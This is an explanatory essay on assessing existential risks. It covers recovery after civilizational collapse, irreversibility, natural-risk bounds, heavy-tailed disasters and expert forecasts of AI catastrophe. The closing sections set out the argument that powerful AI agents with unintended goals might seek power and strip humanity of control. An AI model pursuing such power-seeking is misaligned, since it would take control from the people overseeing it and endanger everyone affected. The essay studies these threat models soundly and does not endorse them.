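Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and overlook the long run unless something prompts them to think about it. The zebra and sterility versions support the first half of this conclusion, since both make human deaths less prominent, although the effect of sterility in the American sample was not statistically significant. The reminder supports the second half. Participants who received it read that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe, whereas the plain description left this open. Some people who read the plain description and saw little difference between 80 and 100 percent may therefore have assumed that the survivors were doomed anyway. The utopia version described both a full recovery and a wonderful future, so its large effect can't be attributed to the wonderful future alone.

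Newer surveys found that people's priorities also depend on how the question is asked. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), about two-thirds of American participants and 70 percent of Chinese participants called extinction within a century bad. In one American sample, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. Another American sample ranked extinction sixth out of eight issues, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

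### Four ways to lose the future

Extinction is only one of the four classes of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's 2013 paper. He sorts them by whether humanity first reaches "technological maturity", meaning levels of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible.

- **Human extinction** comes before maturity. An engineered pandemic with no survivors would be an example.
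- **Permanent stagnation** means that people survive but never reach maturity, perhaps because civilization collapses and nobody manages to rebuild industry.
- **Flawed realization** means that humanity reaches maturity in a form that is bad beyond repair. Machines without any conscious experience might inherit all our technology, for instance, and leave nobody to enjoy it.
- **Subsequent ruination** means that a mature civilization with good prospects later throws them away, as it might in a war between its settlements in space.

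The boundaries are hard to apply because nobody knows where the technological ceiling is. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use three endpoints that are closer to what people could observe: extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the course of civilization and any realistic way of regaining it. By their definition, a civilization can recover without regaining today's institutions or technology. A society that lived well forever with windmills and sailing ships might well count as recovered, though Bostrom's definition would class it as stagnant.

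### What survivors would need

Humanity can recover only if enough people survive to avoid severe inbreeding. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters, describes the "50/500 rule" that conservation biologists have long used. A population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid inbreeding problems in the short term and 500 to keep its ability to adapt in the long term. Some biologists would double both numbers. Effective size accounts for people who don't have children, and it is usually well below the headcount. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, a simulation of Neanderthal extinction, inbreeding effects as strong as those seen in modern humans endangered almost no populations except those that started with 50 individuals.

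In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimates that the minimum number of survivors needed is 100 to 1,000. The upper figure is about one in ten million of the people alive today. She considers disasters that kill 50, 90 and 99.99 percent of humanity, the last two with damaged infrastructure and a colder climate, and thinks direct extinction is unlikely in every case. She guesses that it would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

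Part of Rodriguez's argument is a calculation. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99<sup>800</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it would be about 45 percent, but that assumes a group the size of a small city would almost certainly leave no survivors. The calculation also assumes, as she acknowledges, that the groups' fates are independent. If there were a 5 percent chance of something that killed every group, such as a lasting poison in the air, the chance of extinction would be at least 5 percent however many groups there were.

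Survivors would also need food, and Rodriguez expects leftover stocks to carry some of them through a "grace period" in which they learn to farm and fish. A discouraging precedent is the Franklin expedition, in which more than a hundred fit, well-supplied men died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the Inuit who lived there. But between one and two billion people today already grow their own food as subsistence farmers. Their skills would help much less if crops could not grow at all. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture (2025)* finds that small groups would then struggle to make food from microbes, because the process needs electricity, industrial equipment and minerals such as cobalt that come from a few places.

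Rebuilding an advanced society takes more than having survivors. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a model of how civilizations collapse and recover, represents recovery using the fraction of capability that survives and the delay before rebuilding starts. People can prepare in advance to increase the fraction and shorten the delay. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway holds more than a million seed samples, and several writers have proposed "recovery kits" of essential knowledge. A library can preserve the fact that steel contains carbon more easily than the skill of making steel, which people mostly learn from other people.

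A society rebuilding after a collapse might have to industrialize without easily reached coal, since earlier generations have burned much of it. But metals could be easier to get than they were the first time, because the ruins would contain a lot of refined steel and copper.

### What past collapses can tell us

The best long record of recovery comes from archaeology. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) compared 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years, using the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a stand-in for population. The median downturn lasted 98 years. About a third cut activity by more than half. In 86 percent of cases, activity was still below its starting level when the downturn ended, often because another one soon followed. Populations that suffered downturns more often withstood later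 ones better and recovered more fully.

These findings are encouraging about local disasters, but they apply less well to global ones. Migrants from elsewhere could resettle an emptied valley, but there would be no such migrants if the whole planet were emptied. Modern societies also have little practice at recovering from collapse.

The Black Death is closer in scale to the disasters on today's lists. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, estimate that it killed around 40 percent of Europe's population in about five years. The plague caused great disruption at first. Wages and incomes per person then rose, but the gains lasted only in some parts of Europe. Serfdom declined in the west, and stronger states emerged. According to *Pandemics and cities*, the average city regained its earlier population within two centuries. Cities with good land and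 trade links did better.

Medieval Europe lost 40 percent of its people to the Black Death, and its civilization survived. But Jedwab and colleagues call the plague a comparatively "pure" shock, because it killed people and left the buildings, livestock and fields intact. Most survivors were farmers who could return to the same land with the same tools. A nuclear war would destroy equipment and might ruin harvests for years, and modern cities depend on power and water systems that need specialists to run them. One expert told Rodriguez that some resilience researchers expect the world economy to collapse if 40 percent of people died or stopped working. Rodriguez thinks some regions would keep their essential systems running even if half the world's population died. The Black Death is therefore good evidence about recovery from a very deadly pandemic, but not from a nuclear winter.

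*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) estimates that rebuilding an industrial society from nothing would take 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, assuming a favorable climate. That total includes 2,000 years from hunting and gathering to settled farming, 2,500 from there to a preindustrial state, and 500 to industry. All of these figures are rough. Jehn based the first stage partly on the archaeological downturns, writing that most took 100 to 500 years to recover from, but Riris and colleagues found that only 31 percent lasted that long and almost as many were over within 50 years. Industrialization is even harder to predict because it arguably began only once, in Britain.

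A collapse that took five thousand years to recover from would be a setback on Parfit's view, because that is a two-hundred-thousandth of the billion years he had in mind. But it would be permanent for everyone alive at the time and for some two hundred generations after them. Because "irreversible" could mean either a very long recovery or none, a ranking should give both the expected recovery time and the chance of no recovery.

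### Mass death without extinction, and lock-in without death

A disaster that kills a billion people may still be very unlikely to cause human extinction. In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) suggest treating every global catastrophe as having at least a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and they give the collapse of civilization a 10 percent chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. But they also quote Luke Oman, a nuclear winter researcher, who put the chance that a severe nuclear winter would leave nobody alive at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, which is at most a hundredth of their 1 percent minimum.

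Their reasons are that one disaster can set off another, a smaller population is easier to wipe out, and survivors might lack fuel, a stable climate or enough trust in one another to rebuild. These are good reasons to set the rate above zero, but they don't justify using the same rate for every disaster, which gives a plague that leaves farms intact the same score as a war that darkens the sky. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people live in many places and in very different circumstances, so anyone claiming that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail in all of them.

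The opposite mistake is to overlook lock-in. A permanent change in who holds power may kill nobody, so it can be missing from a list compiled from death tolls. One example is the gradual handover of decisions to AI systems, which Sienicki and Sienicki count as existential only if people lose every realistic way of regaining their influence. A world dictatorship with perfect surveillance could be just as hard to reverse. Past tyrannies have fallen to foreign armies, revolts and quarrels over the succession. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and with good enough surveillance it might have no revolts.

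One way to judge whether a harm can be undone is to ask what later generations would need to reverse it, and whether they would still have it. This also helps us avoid calling every stubborn problem permanent. A bad constitution may last two centuries but still contain a procedure for amending it, while a melted ice sheet might take many thousands of years to regrow even if everyone wanted it restored.

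### The value of waiting

Irreversibility also affects which choices are sensible before anyone knows how an action will turn out. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed this for wild land that people can develop but never restore. If planners may later learn what the land is worth, preserving it now has extra value because they can still choose either option when they know more. This holds even if they don't mind taking risks. Economists call this extra value "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, it requires uncertainty, an irreversible step, and a chance to learn more.

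Suppose an action has an 80 percent chance of a gain of 10 and a 20 percent chance of a loss of 100. If nobody can reverse it, its expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12.

Now suppose that waiting would reveal which case holds, at the cost of a tenth of the benefit. People would then act only in the good case, for a gain of 9, and do nothing in the bad one:

0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = +7.2.

Never acting is worth 0, so waiting is the best of the three choices. If people could instead act at once and undo a bad result for a total loss of 5, the expected value would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = +7. The odds are the same as before, so being able to reverse the action is worth 19 points.

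Waiting can be right even when acting at once looks worthwhile. If the chance of the bad case is only 5 percent, acting now is worth +4.5 and would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting is worth +8.55. With these payoffs, waiting is better whenever the chance of the bad case is above about 1 percent.

The example favors delay because it assumes that people learn the truth. If the test wrongly cleared more than 36 percent of the bad cases, waiting and then trusting the result would be worse than never acting. Delay can also cause permanent harm, as when patients die before a drug is approved. And if a rival takes the irreversible step first, waiting has no further benefit.

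### Can anyone measure humanity's potential?

Many definitions of existential risk refer to the loss of humanity's potential, and critics doubt that this means anything definite. Turchin and Denkenberger call such definitions "rather arbitrary and unmeasurable". They note that aging could count as one of the worst losses of potential, and propose human extinction as the reference point because it is unambiguous. Some also suspect that the idea brings in one group's hopes for the future. Beard and Torres describe the field's first school of thought as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian, meaning that it hoped people would use technology to outgrow their biological limits. Bostrom's idea of technological maturity fits that description, and readers who don't share the hope have little reason to consider it a catastrophe if it isn't fulfilled.

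The best reply is that we need to know which choices a disaster would take away to rank it, and we can judge this without measuring the best possible future. Arrow and Fisher's planners can see a reason to keep the wild land without knowing what it is worth. Bostrom similarly argues that because we may be confused about what is valuable, we should keep humanity in a position to find out. Extinction and an unbreakable tyranny would both take away nearly every choice later generations would have had, including the choice to live simply and ignore technology.

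This reply gives no way to compare extinction with a comfortable stagnation that leaves people some choices but not others. How much the lost choices matter depends on the weight given to future generations. Extinction is easier to define, but a ranking based on extinction alone would give a permanent world tyranny a score of zero. Listing extinction and lock-in separately avoids that, and lets readers who distrust the idea of potential see how much of a hazard's rank depends on it.

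## Estimating how likely the worst outcomes are

A ranking also needs the probability of each hazard's worst outcome. Most of the outcomes at the top of the scale have never happened, so analysts can't look up how often they occur. If they have a very long record, they can infer something about the probability from the fact that the disaster hasn't happened yet. If they have a record of smaller disasters, they can extrapolate to larger ones. If they have a good theory, they can calculate the probability. Otherwise, they have to ask people for estimates.

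### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Humanity's survival so far is evidence about how dangerous nature is. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this evidence to set an upper limit on the chance of extinction from all natural causes combined, including unknown ones.

Suppose nature gives humanity the same small chance of extinction every year, written μ. The chance of surviving for *t* years is then e<sup>−μt</sup>. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If μ were 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting that long would be e<sup>−20</sup>, or about 1 in 500 million, so a rate that high is very hard to believe. To find the limit, we decide how unlikely a run of luck we are prepared to accept, call that *L*, and solve for μ:

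μ = ln(1/*L*) / *t*

If we assume the chance of surviving 200,000 years was at least one in a million, μ can be at most 13.8 / 200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. If we assume the chance was at least one in ten, the limit is 2.3 / 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. A longer survival record gives a lower limit.

| Starting point | Length of record | Limit if *L* is 1 in 10 | Limit if *L* is 1 in a million |
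|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 22,800 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A rate of 1 in 87,000 a year comes to only about 0.1 percent per century. The true rate could be much lower, since these figures are upper limits rather than estimates.

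One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. If science takes a long time to develop, any species that has it will look back on a long record, however dangerous its planet. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that on a very dangerous planet, the few species to develop science would mostly be those that did so early. Suppose natural hazards typically wiped out a species within 1,000 years, and science normally took a million years to appear. The rare species that developed science before dying out would typically have done so in about 1,000 years, so they would see a much shorter record than ours. In their simplest model, correcting for this survivor effect raises the limits by less than a factor of two. The argument fails if science takes an almost fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, but they find this implausible because biological and cultural change always involves some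 luck.

The limit applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over the whole record. Some cases are mixed, such as a natural disease that spreads faster because people fly. The limit clearly does not cover nuclear weapons, which have existed for only 81 years. With *t* at 81 years and *L* at one in ten, the same formula gives a limit of 2.8 percent a year, and a risk that high would make extinction almost certain within a century. For superintelligence, which nobody has built, *t* is zero and the formula does not rule out any level of risk. New technology can also keep adding risks. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, considers it likely that further breakthroughs will make even more devastating weapons possible.

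### Heavy tails

We have long records of wars, epidemics and accidents, but mostly of small ones. How much we can learn from these about large ones depends on the shape of the distribution of event sizes. Human height has a thin tail, so the tallest person in a group of a hundred hardly affects the average. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large events are rare but account for much of the expected harm, so the average depends on events that may not have happened yet.

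The standard example is a power law. The chance that an event is larger than *x* is

P(X > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)<sup>α</sup>

where *m* is the smallest size that counts and the exponent α determines how quickly larger events become rarer. As an illustration, take disasters that kill at least 1,000 people, with an exponent of 0.5, so that an event a hundred times as deadly is ten times as rare. Nobody can die twice, so the largest possible toll is about 8 billion.

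| Deaths in the event | Share of events | Share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 90% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 to 10 million | 9% | 1.6% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 0.9% | 16% |
| More than 1 billion | 0.1% | 82% |

Half of these events kill fewer than 4,000 people, but the long-run average is 5.7 million deaths. A historian with records of 100 such events would typically calculate an average of about 350,000, a sixteenth of the true figure. The historian's average would be too low about 87 percent of the time, because the records would probably contain none of the events that raise the average most. In the remaining cases, one enormous disaster would usually make it far too high.

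Fitting a curve is better than taking an average, but the result is still very uncertain. With a hundred events, a statistician could narrow the exponent to between about 0.4 and 0.6. One event in 250 kills more than a billion people if the exponent is 0.4, compared with one in 4,000 if it is 0.6. These figures also assume that the largest events follow the same law as the small ones. The sizes of past epidemics look heavy-tailed, and the economist Martin Weitzman based a well-known theorem about climate change on a similar tail, but AI has no comparable record to fit.

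Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They divide possible AI catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not seen, and those nobody has imagined. To calculate an expected loss, an analyst must ask how often events happen and how large each one is, but can't ask either question about catastrophes nobody has imagined. They therefore propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the odds and the losses.

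In 2024, the US federal terrorism insurance program asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb scattered radioactive cesium over part of Atlanta. Insurers can do this because they know the buildings, the wind and the policies. They would have much less information about an AI system that escapes control, but writing a similar scenario would at least show which numbers are missing.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

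For some hazards, scientists can calculate a probability from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the total probability, while the case where the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion. The total is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, almost entirely because the argument might be wrong.

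A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. About 11 percent of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors. Even in hospitals, where lives depend on the correct dose, staff get it wrong in 1 to 2 percent of cases.

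Ord and colleagues separate an argument's theory, model and calculations to find where it might fail. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is gravity, the model specifies which bodies matter and where they are, and the calculations work out their paths. The theory of gravity is very secure, but someone might still leave out a planet or mix up units. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

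Extra uncertainty can lower a moderate estimate as easily as raise it, but when a report puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any other answer is higher. Any argument could be wrong, but a second, independent one helps a great deal. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example above falls to about two in a billion. Independent arguments are hard to find because experts in the same field usually rely on the same theories.

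An extreme case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist put the probability below 10<sup>−40</sup>, but no human argument is that reliable. If there were even a one in a trillion chance that the argument was flawed, and a flaw left a one in a trillion chance of disaster, the risk would be 10<sup>−24</sup>. This is still negligible, but it comes from the chance of a flaw, and the physicist's figure is too small to affect it.

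The same formula lowers high estimates. Suppose someone has an argument that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, but thinks the argument has a 50 percent chance of being flawed, and would say 1 percent without it. Their overall estimate should be 5.5 percent. Suppose a skeptic has an argument that the chance is 0.1 percent, but thinks the argument has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and would say 5 percent if it were. The skeptic's overall estimate should be about 1.1 percent. When people allow for mistakes in their arguments, their estimates will often be closer together.

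### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

When there is neither a record nor a reliable theory, researchers are left with expert elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for probabilities. The best-known attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. It brought together 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting political and economic events over short periods.

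The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. Rodriguez estimates that humanity needs at least 100 to 1,000 survivors to recover, so some of these "extinctions" might not be final. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and finally argued in mixed teams. The table gives the median probabilities by 2100. In the AI rows, "experts" refers to the AI specialists.

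| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' probability of extinction from AI was thus about eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups barely changed their minds after months of argument with money at stake. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to pay the winners, so the organizers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers to the long-term questions. This encourages people to consider the other side's reasons, but it also rewards agreement with the crowd when the crowd is wrong.

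The two groups disagreed so much that writers can use the tournament to support quite different claims. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) quotes the 3 percent as the forecasters' estimate of extinction from AI, while *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) quotes the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

The institute followed up in 2023 by having a small group of AI skeptics discuss the question with a small group of people concerned about AI. Lohn reports that the skeptics put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.1 percent and the concerned group put it at 25 percent. Eight weeks of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, mostly asks about developments that people will be able to check within a few years.

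### The 2026 Delphi study

Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a much larger survey, asking 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. It was a Delphi study, in which panelists answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds. Each had worked on AI risk for at least two years or written at least three substantial pieces about it. They rated severity only for risks they said they knew well, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

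The risks came from a taxonomy that an earlier team had distilled from existing lists.

| Area | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security flaws in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and surveillance; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
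| People's use of AI | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| Society and environment | Centralized power; inequality and unemployment; devalued human effort; competitive races; failures of governance; environmental harm |
| Failures of AI systems | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; unreliability; lack of transparency; AI welfare; interactions among many AI systems |

For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. A rubric described each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

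| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
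| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or lock-in |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. They still gave all 24 at least a 5 percent chance if "pragmatic" and cost-effective mitigations were adopted. The survey deliberately described these mitigations only briefly. The next table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

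| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Centralized power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive races | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

The intervals show how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, not how far these experts might be from the truth. Ranking by average severity gives a different order from ranking by the chance of catastrophe. Misalignment, the risk closest to the control problem, had about a 17 percent chance of catastrophe, falling to 9 percent with mitigations. Its chance of catastrophe was higher than that of false information, yet it is not among the top five by average severity. Some panelists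 wrote that AI systems have no goals of their own, while others thought misalignment unlikely but possibly "rapidly catastrophic".

Saeri and colleagues warn that the rubric's anchors may be unequal. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths, though the rubric groups it with one million deaths. Experts may also have focused on the kind of harm that was easiest to picture. The rubric also has a gap, because a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". The researchers created this gap when they raised the top threshold from $10 billion, after finding that some of these risks already cost more than that every year.

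Small changes to the anchors could therefore move a risk above or below 10 percent. The top level also runs from a million deaths to extinction, so the answers can't be used to tell how likely the panel thought extinction was.

The 18 figures also shouldn't be combined into one. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. But the same powerful model could cause several catastrophes at once, and the study had no question about their joint probability. The figures imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is no lower than the largest single estimate, 21.5 percent.

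These estimates are far higher than those from the Persuasion Tournament, which Saeri and colleagues put at 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. Part of the difference is that the tournament set a threshold of about 800 million deaths. The panels also differed, as the Delphi experts were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, who judged only the risks closest to their work. Such people know the subject best but may also be more worried than others. When all 272 experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, though those who rated its severity had ranked it twentieth.

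### Hubinger's ten percent

In early September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He posted this after a colleague resigned over the danger of superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considered current risks low and was referring to a future without proper safeguards. His post gives the number without that condition, which makes it a stronger claim.

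Many readers objected to the number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that it sounds scientific although no data support it. She also restates the deadline as 2030, which more than doubles the implied annual risk, from about 1 percent for 10 percent over ten years to about 2.4 percent for 10 percent by the end of 2030. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that the public takes such a figure for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who has called 10 percent "not unreasonable", agrees that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

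The public is likely to misunderstand these numbers because specialists use them differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. To most other people it sounds like a serious danger, since hardly anyone would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects instead that these estimates don't specify the hazard, what is exposed to it, or why it is vulnerable. If AI helps someone design a deadly virus, the virus is the direct hazard, and epidemiologists may know more about its effects than AI researchers do. The objection is a good reason to break an estimate into parts, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith does with a chain of probabilities for loss of control. AI would still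 add to the risk in the virus case, because making such a virus cheaper and easier to design raises the chance that somebody will design one.

### False precision, and why people still need a number

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky has a more general objection to the estimates. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, distinguishes risk, where the distribution of outcomes is known, from uncertainty, where there are no cases from which to construct one. Existential threats fall under uncertainty, so treating the chance of extinction like lottery odds, which are an example of risk, creates an "illusion of precision". *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* similarly argues that a 15 percent chance of doom is a different kind of number from an engineer's estimate that a bridge will collapse. Neither work calls for banning the numbers, and Gunitsky accepts them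 if everyone understands that they express a person's confidence.

The reply is that governments and companies have to decide what to do anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large trials to draw on either. When "doing nothing" is one of the options, people have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities. A government that refuses to pay for a safeguard is acting as if the risk were too small to justify the cost, whether or not anyone has written down a probability.

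Lohn proposes replacing the single figure with measures that show how much of it comes from ignorance. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might estimate a one in three chance of rolling a star. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides, so your "Belief" is 1/6. Since only two sides are definitely blank, the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The difference between the two measures comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

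Two people who both say 25 percent for an AI catastrophe may therefore mean very different things. One might have strong evidence on both sides, with 25 percent of it pointing to catastrophe and 75 percent against. The other might have almost no evidence, with 0.1 percent for, 0.3 percent against, and the rest ignorance. Lohn's method distinguishes these two cases, which a single probability can't do. The second person's Belief is 0.1 percent and their Plausibility is 99.7 percent. However, that range alone is little help to a minister deciding whether to fund a safeguard.

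It often helps to check whether the disagreement would change the decision. Take a safeguard that cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth. It would save about 820,000 expected lives if the skeptics' estimate of 0.1 percent is right, and about 205 million if the concerned group's 25 percent is. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, even the skeptics should be willing to pay about $8 trillion for the safeguard. The two groups would disagree only about measures that cost more than that, perhaps including a very long halt to AI development.

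This calculation is weakest in assuming that the safeguard works. If it removed only a millionth of the risk, the skeptics' estimate would justify spending $80 million. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, makes a similar calculation for mathematicians who work on AI safety, and finds that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10 to 9.9 percent, would save over eight million expected lives. Whether mathematicians could achieve such a reduction matters more to the decision than whether the total risk is 10 percent or 5.

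### How forecasters have scored

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but the same forecasters also made predictions about nearer events that can be checked. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and the AI experts put it at 8.6 percent. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025.

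Participants in the tournament also predicted how well AI would do on three other tests: competition mathematics problems, exam questions from dozens of subjects, and questions about long passages of text. AI also improved faster on these than both groups expected. On average across all four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual results a probability of about 10 percent, and the AI experts about 25 percent.

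This record weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, since anyone who expects slow progress will also expect less danger from AI this century. It doesn't show that the experts' 3 percent is right, because neither group has a record of predicting whether people could keep control of AI, which is a different question from how fast it will improve.

AI systems now make such forecasts too. Harford describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, that asks AI forecasters about disasters ranging from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage to the loss of a tenth of humanity. Its members include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his work on superforecasters. The AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. They estimate the chance of a catastrophe from any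 cause at 8.5 percent by 2050.

The smaller disasters on the project's list will make it possible to test these forecasters within a few years. If they are badly wrong about accidents that kill a thousand people, there will be little reason to trust their forecasts of disasters that kill a billion. Success with the smaller events would be weaker evidence that they can forecast the largest ones, because an AI system that escaped human control might do harm in a way no earlier accident had.

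## Why a superintelligent system might not stay under human control

No AI system has ever taken lasting control away from people, so any estimate of the chance that one will depends on an argument. Joe Carlsmith wrote one of the most careful versions. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the argument, lists Carlsmith's six claims about the years up to 2070:

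1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, meaning systems that make plans and carry them out.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build agents with the goals people intend than agents with other goals that still look good enough to use.
4. Some agents of the second kind will seek power over people, with large effects.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
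6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The incentives are already visible. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes models that operate computers, work with one another and carry out research projects. He expects the next few years to bring jumps in ability at least as large as those of the past three. Most of the dispute is about the third and fourth claims, that intended goals are hard to instill and that agents without those goals will seek power.

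### A capable machine with the wrong purpose

A machine can harm its owner by doing exactly what its program specifies. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an example in a 1959 lecture, published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), in which a bottle factory is programmed to maximize production. The owner could go bankrupt from unsalable bottles before learning that the factory should have stopped six months earlier. This could happen without any malfunction, because the program leaves out the owner's reason for wanting bottles.

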